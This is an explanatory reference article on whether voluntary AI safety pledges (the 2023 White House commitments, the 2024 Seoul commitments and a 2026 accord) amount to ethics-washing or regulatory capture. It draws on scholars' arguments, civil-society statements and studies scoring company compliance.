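# Voluntary AI commitments as ethics-washing and capture: the case made by AI ethics scholars and civil society

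## What is ethics-washing, and what did Ben Wagner argue in 2018?

Ethics-washing is the use of ethical language, ethics boards or codes of principles to look responsible while avoiding legal duties or real change. Scholars and campaigners took up the word around 2018, when technology companies were publishing AI principles and hiring ethicists. In his introduction to the special issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), Ben Green cites a count of 36 prominent sets of AI principles, of which two appeared in 2014 and 16 in 2018. The word now stands for a broader complaint that AI companies' promises about their own conduct are a poor substitute for law and may help to prevent legislation.

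A *voluntary commitment*, or pledge, is a company's public promise about how it will develop or release AI. The promise itself carries no legal penalty for breach. *Self-regulation* is the wider practice of an industry making and policing its own rules. *Binding law* means statutes and regulations that a public authority or court can enforce. The pledges now in dispute are the White House commitments that seven companies made in July 2023, the Seoul commitments that 16 companies first signed in May 2024, and the White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026. The Seoul signatories promised, among other things, to publish a *safety framework*, a document setting out which AI risks the company will test for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold.

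Critics make three claims about pledges, and each needs its own evidence. The first is substitution, meaning that a pledge takes the place of a law that ought to exist. The second is *regulatory capture*, which happens when rules, or the bodies that make them, come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. In AI, the charge is that companies write the standards by which everyone else will judge them. The third is *forestalling*, meaning that a voluntary step delays binding law or makes it less likely. (This is different from *federal preemption*, the American term for federal rules displacing state laws.) Someone can accept one of these claims and reject another. For example, companies could write an entire pledge and still speed up legislation, because legislators would then have a draft to copy.

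### Wagner's essay

Ben Wagner's *Ethics as an escape from regulation* (2018) is mostly about the use of ethics as a substitute for regulation. Wagner, then an assistant professor at the Vienna University of Economics and Business, called the five-page paper a "provocation" in his abstract. He coined neither "ethics-washing" nor "ethics-shopping", the two terms in its subtitle. In a footnote, he credits "ethics-washing" to Chris Marsden, a scholar of internet law, speaking at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May 2018. "Ethics-shopping" means choosing, among many ethical frameworks, the one that is least demanding or most convenient. Wagner took the term from *Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* (2018), a statement by the EU's main ethics advisers, the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, who attributed the danger of ethics-shopping to regulatory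 patchworks.

Wagner never quite defines ethics-washing. Green later defined it as "embracing the language of ethics to defuse criticism and resist government regulation" with no commitment to behave ethically. Because this definition includes a motive, the charge is harder to prove than it sounds. Ethics-washing is different from "AI-washing", a term that *AI-washing* (2025) uses for companies that overstate or hide their use of AI.

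The essay begins with policy makers who agreed that something must be done about technology but could not say what. Wagner argues that "ethics" then began to pass for a policy in its own right. It offered an "easy" or "soft" option to governments that could not or would not regulate, and it gave some meaning to companies' existing self-regulatory schemes. He therefore calls ethics the new "industry self-regulation". He connects this with a growing tendency to treat the state as the problem. For example, Microsoft had proposed an international body for attributing cyberattacks with a fairly minor role for governments, and the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had suggested leaving governments out of such a body altogether.

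Wagner's first case is Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. A British hospital trust had shared the health data of 1.6 million people with DeepMind without a legal basis. Wagner describes a conference panel at which a member of DeepMind's ethics team repeatedly insisted that the company acted ethically and blamed the British government for the data sharing. A version of his text quoted in DataEthics.eu's *Ethics washing is when ethics is a substitute for regulation* identifies the event as the 2018 Conference on World Affairs. This is one anecdote about one speaker. It shows her using ethics to deflect attention from a breach of an existing law, but it doesn't show that ethics prevented a new law.

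Wagner's second case is more important to his argument, and it faults a government body, the European Commission. In 2018 the Commission announced that it would draft AI ethics guidelines based on the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. Wagner asks why, if that was the aim, it did not simply call for those rights to be implemented in digital technology. He does not consider that the Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they apply EU law, but reaches private companies mainly through legislation. This limit strengthens his demand, because he wanted the Commission to state what the legislation would look like and when it would come.

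Without one, he argues, the guidelines turn enforceable rights into "potential fundamental rights", and people have no legal recourse when a company violates them. The Commission did threaten stricter rules, so the guidelines operated under what political scientists call the shadow of hierarchy, where an industry behaves because the state might otherwise step in. Since the Commission named no conditions for stepping in, Wagner infers that companies would have to violate the rights often, and publicly, before it acted. He asks whether someone who believes in the framework should therefore break it as often as possible. (The Commission later proposed binding rules, and the EU AI Act is now law.) He also objected to the selection of rights, because the principles the Commission planned to build on covered human dignity and added sustainability but left out freedom of assembly and cultural rights.

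Neither case shows a company's pledge displacing a statute. Wagner wrote five years before the first White House commitments. He explains how such substitution could work but does not measure how often it happens.

Nor does he want less ethics. He says early on that his criticism does not do justice to the many people who think hard about ethical frameworks for technology, and he ends by warning that ethics itself suffers when governments and companies use it as a stand-in for law. What he proposes is a way of telling "thick" approaches, which deserve to be taken seriously, from "thin" ones. A thick approach meets at least six criteria:

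1. It involves all relevant stakeholders from outside, early and regularly.
2. It has a mechanism for independent external oversight, which need not be public.
3. Its procedures make clear why the organisation took each decision.
4. It keeps a stable list of standards and can plausibly justify choosing some values, ethics and rights over others.
5. Its ethics do not substitute for fundamental rights or human rights.
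6. It states clearly how its commitments relate to existing law, and in particular what happens when the two conflict.

Wagner says DeepMind's efforts and the Commission's plan both fall short on many of these, but he does not go through them one by one. He thinks the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, comes much closer. None of the six requires a new statute, and a company could write a pledge that met them all, though its lawyers would probably find the sixth the hardest.

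### The expert group and the Google council

The guidelines that Wagner had criticised when they were still planned came out on 8 April 2019. Two months earlier, the chair of the European Group on Ethics, Christiane Woopen, had told the Commission's president of "serious concerns" about the early work, as Research Professional News reported in *Ethicist raises serious concerns about Commission approach to AI* (2019). Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz, had spent nine months working on the text as one of 52 experts. In his op-ed *Ethics washing made in Europe*, he called the result "a compromise of which I am not proud", but also the best in the world on the subject.

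*No red lines*, by Chris Klöver and Alexander Fanta, gives the fullest account of what happened inside the group. The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, who develops algorithms for the retailer Zalando, to define "red lines", things nobody in Europe should do with AI. Their list included autonomous weapons research, citizen scoring, automated facial identification, and AI systems that hide what they are. Industry members pressed for the term to be removed, and neither "red lines" nor "non-negotiable" remains in the final text. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, also a member, gave the reporters much the same account as Metzinger. *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics* (2020), by Linnet Taylor and Lina Dencik, also quotes corporate participants saying that "the word 'red lines' cannot be in this document".

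Companies and their lobby associations held 26 of the 52 seats, while four members were experts in ethics. Pachl's complaint about this concerns capture, whereas Metzinger's is about delay. He told university leaders in April 2019 that firms cultivate ethical debates in order to "delay, postpone, avoid" regulation, as Times Higher Education reported in *Big tech funding AI ethics research to 'delay and avoid' regulation*. The group had paused its discussion of legislation in November 2018 because members feared that the ethics guidelines would miss their deadline. Klöver and Fanta remark that this pause suited the industry, but nobody has produced evidence that companies planned it. Nor was industry responsible for every deletion. A section on long-term risks was removed after two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if it stayed.

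Floridi had meanwhile agreed to advise Google. In late March 2019 the company announced an eight-member Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, which was to meet four times that year. The council was meant to help Google apply the AI principles it had adopted after staff revolted over a military contract, according to Mark Bergen's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* (2019). One appointee was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Nearly 2,500 employees signed a petition against her because of her views on gay and transgender people and on immigrants, and another member resigned. Google closed the council after "barely more than one week", according to Vox's *Google cancels AI ethics board in response to outcry* (2019).

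The episode is weak evidence that corporate ethics boards are empty, because the council collapsed over its membership before it could advise on anything, though people often cite it as proof. The council's design is better evidence, and several of the experts interviewed for MIT Technology Review's *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council* criticized it. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said such boards need public accountability and "real oversight authority". Sam Gregory of the human rights group Witness wanted the board to have the power to refuse projects. Irina Raicu of Santa Clara University noted that Google had never explained how it picked the members, a failure on Wagner's third criterion. Most of the experts wanted a stronger board, and only some, such as Os Keyes of the University of Washington, directed readers to their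 elected representatives instead.

### Bietti's reply

By the end of 2019, "ethics" had become close to a term of abuse in technology policy. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Elettra Bietti (2020) agreed that companies were using ethics as a façade, but thought the critics had gone too far. She objected to "ethics bashing", the habit of dismissing moral philosophy along with the corporate programmes that use its name.

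Bietti's revised 2021 version mainly criticizes Paul Nemitz, a European Commission official who had asked which problems of AI society can safely be left to ethics and which need enforceable, democratic rules. Bietti argues that this question misdescribes law, because anyone who writes or interprets a statute makes moral commitments in doing so, a view she takes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. She also faults critics who set a narrow "ethics" against a broad "justice", since arguments about justice are themselves moral arguments.

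Some of Bietti's criticism applies to Wagner. He too calls ethics "distinct from the law and human rights", and his quip about industry self-regulation defines the word by how companies use it. On Bietti's view, Wagner's complaint that a code of principles is no substitute for a right is itself an ethical argument. Wagner could concede all of this and lose very little, because his main point is that nobody can sue to enforce a principle, and Bietti's point about where law gets its moral content does not change that.

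In fact, she is harsher on companies than he is. She argues that ethics staff will mostly serve the company as long as it makes the final decision. Their inquiry loses much of its value if they aren't allowed to question the employer's business model, and even honest work can persuade the public that a dispute is settled. She reports that Apple forbade its in-house philosopher to make public appearances. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition in June 2020 because of political pressure after the death of George Floyd, not because of internal ethics review. She allows for exceptions, and accepts that self-regulation can be welcome where a public agency would be ineffective. The exceptions may matter more than she suggests, since Taylor and Dencik, who interviewed people in industry as well as activists and scholars, found considerable variation in how firms use ethics.

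In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing* (2026), Edward Harcourt, who directs Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, argues that people who criticise AI can easily use the criticism to hide their own share in the values and behaviour built into it. Even if he is right, his argument concerns the critics' honesty and leaves open whether a pledge can substitute for a law.

### Telling washing from the real thing

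Recent work has tried to make the charge testable. In *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, Justin Biddle, John Nelson and Olajide Olugbade (2025) argue that a corporate ethics office is not merely symbolic if it has real power inside the organisation. This test fills a gap in Wagner's list, which does not directly cover whether the ethics staff can stop a product. The test is harder to apply from outside. Lisa Herzog, Marijn Hoijtink and colleagues, in *When There's no Fun in Funding*, describe how hard ethics-washing can be to identify, and even the ethicists who take part may be unable to notice it.

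For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026), Melissa Wilfley, Mengting Ai and Madelyn Rose Sanfilippo collected 424 articles published on OpenAI's website between December 2015 and July 2025. They found "ethics" or a related form in 16 of them, or 3.8%, and 11 of those 16 used it once. The article that used it most announced the hiring of a compliance officer whose previous job title included the word. In 2024 alone, "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times and "ethics" seven times. Ethics words were more common in OpenAI's research publications, which address a more academic audience, appearing in 17.2% of them.

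Wilfley and colleagues conclude that there is significant ethics-washing at OpenAI, but their numbers do not really support that. Ethics-washing means using ethical language as cover, and a company that rarely mentions ethics is a poor example of it. They also did not compare OpenAI's statements with its conduct, which they leave to future research. Their count does show that the vocabulary has changed since Wagner wrote. In 2018 the companies were publishing ethics principles, and the promises they signed in Seoul six years later were titled Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

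## What did civil society say about the pledges, and were they kept?

Governments began collecting safety promises from AI companies in 2023. Most of the campaign groups that responded welcomed the promises and asked for legislation as well. Few rejected them outright, but some predicted that the companies would not keep them. That prediction is the easiest part of the critics' case to check, because researchers have since compared the promises with what the companies disclosed.

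### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, on 21 July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The companies promised to:

1. test models before release, using staff and outside experts who try to make them misbehave ("red-teaming");
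2. share information about risks with each other and with governments;
3. protect model weights, the numbers someone would need to copy a model;
4. reward outsiders who report flaws;
5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, for example with watermarks;
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how people should use them;
7. research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy;
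8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

The pledges were narrow in scope. As Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the July text applied to models more powerful than any then on the market, so GPT-4 and Claude 2 fell outside it. The September version applied to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. The companies intended to keep the promises until regulations covering the same issues came into force. On paper, this made the pledge temporary, but it had no end date and could last a long time.

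The Electronic Privacy Information Center noted in *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) that the announcement did not explain how anyone would hold the companies to their commitments. Its deputy director, Caitriona Fitzgerald, said that voluntary commitments were "not enough when it comes to Big Tech" and asked Congress and federal regulators for enforceable rules. She said the White House agreed with her.

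Other groups were more positive. Nicole Gill applauded the administration in Accountable Tech's *Statement on Big Tech Companies' Commitment to Voluntary AI Safeguards* (2023) and called independent testing and watermarks "important first steps". She also wanted companies to prove their products safe before releasing them, which no signatory had promised to do. Maya Wiley, who led a coalition of more than 240 civil rights organisations, welcomed the pledge in The Leadership Conference's *AI Companies' Voluntary Commitment to Implementing Safeguards Is Important First Step* (2023). She said past voluntary efforts had not ensured consumer safety, but her members would work to make this one succeed.

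James Steyer predicted most plainly that the pledges would fail. In Common Sense Media's *Statement on White House Commitment to Managing the Risks* (2023), he said that many technology companies "do not actually walk the walk" on voluntary pledges. He cited a decade of social media, during which he thought companies had offered "lip service" and put profit first. Gill made a similar remark about Big Tech's history. None of these four groups said the pledge would delay legislation.

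Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, objected to the negotiation itself. "We really shouldn't have the government compromising with companies," she said in Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech's voluntary AI safety commitments*. She suspected that the wording was vague because the companies would accept nothing more specific. She also thought the attention to models that might copy themselves was not "grounded thinking about actual risks". This last objection would also apply to a binding law that focused on the same risks.

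### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made further promises to the British and South Korean governments. Nine of them had already signed the White House commitments: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other seven were G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Four more companies joined later.

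Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable. Signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. This promise is more demanding than anything on the White House list, because keeping it could require a company to give up a product.

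The Seoul commitments carry no penalty, and no outside body rules on whether a company has exceeded its own limits. The full text, archived as AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), requires companies to be open about how they carry out the promises, but makes a large exception where openness would make their models more dangerous or give away commercial secrets to an extent "disproportionate to the societal benefit". It names no one else to weigh that benefit, so in practice each company does. Companies should still give fuller details to "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate".

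Yoshua Bengio, the Turing Award winner, was pleased with the promise to halt dangerous models but said the commitments would "obviously" need regulation alongside them, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The same article noted that four developers had agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let Britain's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. According to an April 2024 Politico report, three of them had yet to do so.

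Adam Cantwell-Corn of Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say over data and AI, gave the harshest judgement in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review*. He called voluntary regulation "a classic play by powerful industries to deflect and stave off mandatory regulation" and described the pledges as a form of regulatory capture. Yet he praised the summit for paying more attention to known harms. Ima Bello of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, also saw an element of capture, but valued the summits as a rare place where the United States and China discuss AI safety.

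Matt Davies of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, welcomed the agreements as a signal, but said governments had negotiated before giving regulators the power to keep a product off the market. He said this left companies with "all the leverage, because they can simply decide to walk away". He wanted regulators to have that power first, as they do for medicines.

Several of the magazine's industry interviewees disagreed about the remedy. Jamie Moles of the security firm ExtraHop "wasn't so impressed" by the promises, because OpenAI had just disbanded its long-term risk team. But he trusted politicians even less, and preferred that company leaders state publicly what they would do.

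### The 2026 accord

President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed both earlier pledges, were not among the six. The accord has what Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes as four layers of oversight:

1. internal controls on the company's models;
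2. an internal team that monitors and audits them;
3. an independent external auditor that assesses whether the controls work;
4. a committee of the company's board that reviews the reports of both sets of auditors.

The Associated Press noted, in NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), that the companies were already doing or had previously promised some of what the accord covers. The accord contains the sentence "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations", which is weaker than the 2023 text, where regulation was anticipated and not called optional. Earlier on the day of the signing, Trump promised that the government would not support calls for "guardrails" on AI.

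Trump described the accord as "morally binding". He said he would appoint someone to oversee it, and suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The signed text had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "aim" to have their board committees meet by then, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. There is no deadline for completing an audit. The first deadline has not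 yet passed, so it is too early to say whether the companies have kept the accord.

The reception was cooler than in 2023. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the deal for Axios as "police yourselves". The progressive news site Common Dreams headlined its report *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press he was sceptical of putting so much faith in self-policing, and pointed to recent hacking incidents involving AI. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said the only way to reduce the harms was legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. Shri Narayanan, also at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation against the freedom needed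 for innovation, including in safety.

### Scoring the 2023 commitments

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to find out whether companies kept the White House commitments. They divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text, and applied them to all 16 signatories. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator, 480 scores in all, using only documents that the company itself had published by the end of 2024. When the two disagreed, the whole team decided the score.

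The average company satisfied 53% of the 30 indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The original seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023.

A "no" in this scheme can mean that a company broke its promise, or that it kept the promise but published nothing about it. This ambiguity matters most for the promise to protect model weights, which had the worst results, because companies have a good reason to keep their security arrangements quiet. The paper also gives two averages for this promise, 17% and 22.9%. The gap comes entirely from Palantir, which is listed in the text among eleven companies with no points but has full marks in the score table.

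Companies scored highest on watermarking, averaging 92%, but half of them had no models that produce sound or images and received most of their points for having nothing to watermark. The eight that did have such models averaged 84%, still higher than the average for any other promise.

The sixth promise, on public reporting, is the clearest test because companies promised disclosure itself, so failing to report on a model within the pledge's scope is a breach. The average score was 64%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps to advertise them, but only five published safety evaluations. The test is still imperfect because Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model, and some flagships may not have been powerful enough for the pledge to cover.

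Another problem was that vague promises were hard to score. The companies had committed "generally" to things like protecting children and empowering their trust and safety teams, and the text did not define what would be enough. The two scorers agreed on only 76% of the pairs before discussion. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse material. This gives some support to Bender's suspicion about the wording, at least about its effects, but nobody has shown that the companies insisted on vague wording.

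The scores don't measure whether the pledge changed anything. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first seven companies scored higher because the promises already suited the way they worked. If so, a company could comply almost perfectly by carrying on as before. Steyer's prediction about "many" companies still looks reasonable, since half of these companies could show proof for no more than half of the indicators. But some could document four-fifths of the pledge, which doesn't fit the stronger view that signatories ignored it.

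### The election accord

In February 2024, 27 companies signed an accord in Munich against deceptive AI content in elections. The campaign group Free Press responded in *Big Tech's Voluntary Accord* that companies make such promises every election cycle and "then fail to fully deliver". A year later the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, reviewed the results in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). This second study used a more lenient method than the first and also found gaps in what companies disclosed.

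The companies had three chances to report on eight commitments: a letter from Senator Mark Warner, the accord's own website and a request from the Brennan Center. About 85% gave the senator at least some information, but fewer than half used either of the other two. Twelve answered the Brennan Center. Across all three, companies addressed an average of 66.4% of the commitments. The reviewers took every claim as true and rated each commitment as met, partly met or not met based on how much specific action the company described.

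So 66.4% measures how much the companies talked about their commitments, not how many they kept. The "not met" ratings need the same caution. In its appendix, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), the Brennan Center explains that 65.5% of these ratings went to companies that had sent no report. Failing to report matters because the signatories had promised transparency to the public, but it doesn't show what their products did during the 2024 elections.

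The Brennan Center, which had praised the accord at the signing, still called it "a positive step" but concluded that such promises cannot replace enforceable regulation. It also proposed that signatories pay into a common fund for independent audits, though the promises would remain voluntary. Some groups still want more companies to sign. Verified Voting, an election-security organisation, asked technology companies in its *Open Letter re AI Elections* (2026) to commit to the same accord for future elections.

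### Did the Seoul signatories publish their frameworks?

The Seoul promise is easier to check, because anyone can see whether a document exists. When the deadline passed in February 2025, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that most of the 16 companies, including Mistral AI, Meta and xAI, had failed to meet every part of the promise.

Some signatories published frameworks later. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the research organisation METR, includes frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies that have now signed. Ten of those 12 were among the original 16 signatories. Mistral AI, Inflection, Zhipu AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and two later signatories, 01.AI and MiniMax, have published nothing. IBM has summarised its existing practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

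Even this simple count can be disputed. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) lists Zhipu AI, under its newer name z.AI, as having published a framework. It also lists Anthropic and xAI as having implemented most of theirs, based on the companies' own survey answers. The institute could not tell how far Google DeepMind and Meta had implemented theirs.

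A published framework may still commit a company to very little. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are partly to be expected, because those industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that adopted the best practices from across the twelve frameworks would have scored 54%, so most of the companies could do much better by copying what others already do.

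The Seoul text requires thresholds that make it possible to assess whether a company has breached them, but Stelling and colleagues found that many rely on words like "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them in measurable terms. The signatories also agreed to explain publicly any changes to their approach, yet some frameworks became weaker without a clear justification. In both cases, the companies appear to have broken their commitments, and readers can see this without access to the companies. The study did not measure whether companies follow their frameworks day to day.

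The problem with thresholds remained in July 2026. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute was still urging OpenAI to make its thresholds measurable and externally enforceable. The institute also wanted OpenAI's leaders to give up their power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group.

### The pledges against Wagner's criteria

Wagner's six criteria provide another way to compare the pledges. The table applies them to each pledge's terms, as published or reported, not to what the companies did afterwards. The ratings are this reference's own, not Wagner's.

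| Wagner's criterion | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside participation | Partly: outside experts help test models | Weak: companies explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" | No provision reported beyond the auditor |
| Independent external oversight | No | No: outside evaluation only "as appropriate" | Partly: an external auditor, hired by the company |
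| Clear reasons for decisions | Weak: reports cover models, not decisions | Partly: companies explain their thresholds, with a commercial exception | No: reports go to the board |
| Stable, justified standards | Partly: a fixed list, but vague | Weak: each company sets and may revise its own | Not yet: internal standards due January 2027 |
| No substitute for rights | Partly: covers bias and privacy, but creates no rights | Not addressed | Not addressed in the reported terms |
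| Clear relation to existing law | Partly: runs alongside existing law until new rules arrive | Weak: thresholds should fit international agreements | Weak: may become law "over time" |

The 2026 accord does better than its predecessors on oversight, the issue campaigners had pressed hardest. How much better depends on the auditor's terms of engagement. Wagner accepted that oversight need not be public, so a confidential audit could satisfy him, but only if the auditor were independent of the company paying for it.

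## Do voluntary pledges let companies set their own standards?

Each company that signed the 2026 accord will hire the auditor that checks its controls. Critics who speak of capture see such choices as part of a longer process in which companies' own decisions become public policy.

Setting a standard starts with deciding which risks count. The accord is under 400 words long and asks for "robust internal controls" in areas including cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, according to New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026). The reported terms omit bias and privacy, which the 2023 commitments covered. The company then decides how much of each risk to tolerate. A commentary in Fortune (2026) called the safety frameworks of Anthropic and OpenAI "serious efforts" but added that each company "sets its own thresholds and its own level of transparency". The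 company also chooses who tests its models and how much of the results to publish.

The argument that pledges amount to capture depends on governments adopting the companies' terms as the baseline for policy, since a company that sets rules only for itself does not capture anyone. Smaller rivals and the public must then argue within those terms, for instance about where a threshold should lie rather than whether anyone should build the system at all.

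### The AI Now Institute's version

AI Now made parts of this argument before any government had collected a pledge. In *AI Now Report 2018*, Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018) wrote that internal governance at most technology companies was failing to ensure accountability for AI. Google was their main example. Its AI principles listed applications it would not pursue, including technology whose purpose contravenes human rights principles, but the public could not tell who would oversee the principles. Journalists then revealed that Google was quietly developing a censored search engine for China, which its chief executive defended as "exploratory", and it was left to Google to decide whether the project broke the rule it had written.

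Whittaker and colleagues also drew on an early account of how companies choose which risks to discuss, a review of prominent "vision statements" for ethical AI. The statements tended to leave ethical decisions to a small circle of experts and to treat technological progress as inevitable, which left only the question of how to build the technology well.

Meredith Whittaker and Kate Crawford, the report's two best-known authors, also held posts at Google and Microsoft. They recommended changes inside companies as well as regulation by specialist agencies. They wanted employees on boards of directors, external ethics boards, and outside experts who could audit important systems and publish what they found.

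A year later, the institute put more weight on who had restrained the industry. *AI Now 2019 Report* (Crawford, Dobbe and colleagues, 2019) followed campaigns such as tenants' opposition to facial recognition in housing. It credited community groups, workers, journalists and researchers, "not corporate AI ethics statements and policies", with pressing for limits (quoted in The Next Web, *AI Now 2019 report slams government use of facial recognition, biased AI*, 2019). By 2023, the institute's annual report was about the concentration of power in the largest technology companies.

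Amba Kak, AI Now's executive director, objected to the closed-door talks behind the White House commitments of July 2023. O'Brien and Miller (2023) reported for the Associated Press, in *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, that some commitments called for outside oversight but didn't detail who would audit the technology. Linda Griffin of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, called the pledges a good but small first step. In *How to Avoid Repeating the Self Regulatory Fallacy with AI*, Griffin wanted the discussions to include civil society groups, academics and "mission oriented corporations", which presumably include Mozilla.

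That autumn, before the summit at Bletchley Park, more than 100 organisations wrote to the British government to complain about who had been left out. Kak attended as one of three civil society representatives. According to the AI Now Institute, she praised the commitments to test models before deployment, but warned of "further entrenching the dominance of a handful of private actors".

The institute has since widened its criticism. In April 2025, Heidy Khlaaf, its chief AI scientist, published a report on the national security risks of weakened AI safety frameworks. That July, Kak and her co-director, Sarah Myers West, said "Big Tech interests" had written the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to the AI Now Institute's *White House unveils sweeping plan to win global AI race through deregulation*. More than 90 organisations launched a rival plan.

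AI Now itself has access to lawmakers. In June 2026, according to the institute's announcements, Myers West testified before the Senate Banking Committee and a colleague testified before a House subcommittee. Testifying at a hearing is not the same as helping with the drafting, but it does mean that lawmakers hear from people other than the companies.

### What Wei and colleagues' experts said

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. One interviewee worked for Congress and another used to. The others came from universities, research organisations, think tanks, an advocacy group and a philanthropic foundation. Four of the interviews were with people at European or British organisations. The researchers did not approach anyone who then worked for a company that develops general-purpose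 AI.

Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer showed the expert a table of ways industry can influence policy, asked for any that were missing, and then asked which mattered most in AI.

| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy: lobbying, private meetings, dinners | 13 |
| Academic capture: shaping research through money and computing power | 10 |
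| Information management: withholding facts or releasing flattering ones | 9 |
| Status: officials' deference to technical experts and chief executives | 7 |
| Media capture: sponsored content, joint events, personal ties | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction: slowing the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload: sending officials more than they can assess | 1 |
| Private threats | 0 |
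| Revolving door, group identity, relationship networks, private regulators, public relations | 3 to 6 each |

Experts worried that voluntary pledges such as the 2023 White House commitments and Anthropic's safety framework "essentially" set the agenda for regulation, as a think-tank executive put it. A former congressional staffer explained that if the law requires only what a large company already does, that company spends little on compliance while its competitors have to catch up.

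Wei and colleagues are more cautious than many people who cite capture. They do not think agenda-setting is always harmful and say self-regulation can often be beneficial. Most of their interviewees did not believe that companies had already captured American AI policy, and the researchers warn readers not to conclude that companies have done so.

Interviews suit this subject because much influence happens in private, and a staffer who sat through the meetings can describe a method that no public record would show. But the counts are weak evidence of how often companies use each method, and no evidence of whether it changed a rule. Experts thought agenda-setting important in fifteen interviews, after the interviewer had shown them a table that included it. The sample was not random. Leaving out company staff made the answers less self-serving, but those staff are the people who know what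 the companies intended. The interviews also took place before the Seoul commitments and the 2026 accord, so they are not evidence of how those agreements came about.

Capture is hard to identify because people disagree about what the public interest requires. Wei and colleagues define it as a policy outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence, but their interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Someone who puts innovation first may therefore support a policy that AI Now considers captured, even if they agree on all the facts about the lobbying.

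A larger count has the same problem. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 news articles about the EU AI Act negotiations and the summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. The most common kinds were "narrative capture", such as the claim that regulation stifles innovation, and violations or contentious readings of existing law. An executive who says regulation stifles innovation is trying to influence policy, and may be right. Under Wei and colleagues' definition, this is capture only if the argument succeeds and the public is worse off. The 249 cases are therefore good evidence of corporate pressure but much weaker evidence that governments gave in to it.

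### Who else has the expertise?

Defenders of industry involvement reply that regulators need it because companies know how their models work and have access to them before anyone else does. Wei and colleagues accept this and call some industry participation inevitable and desirable.

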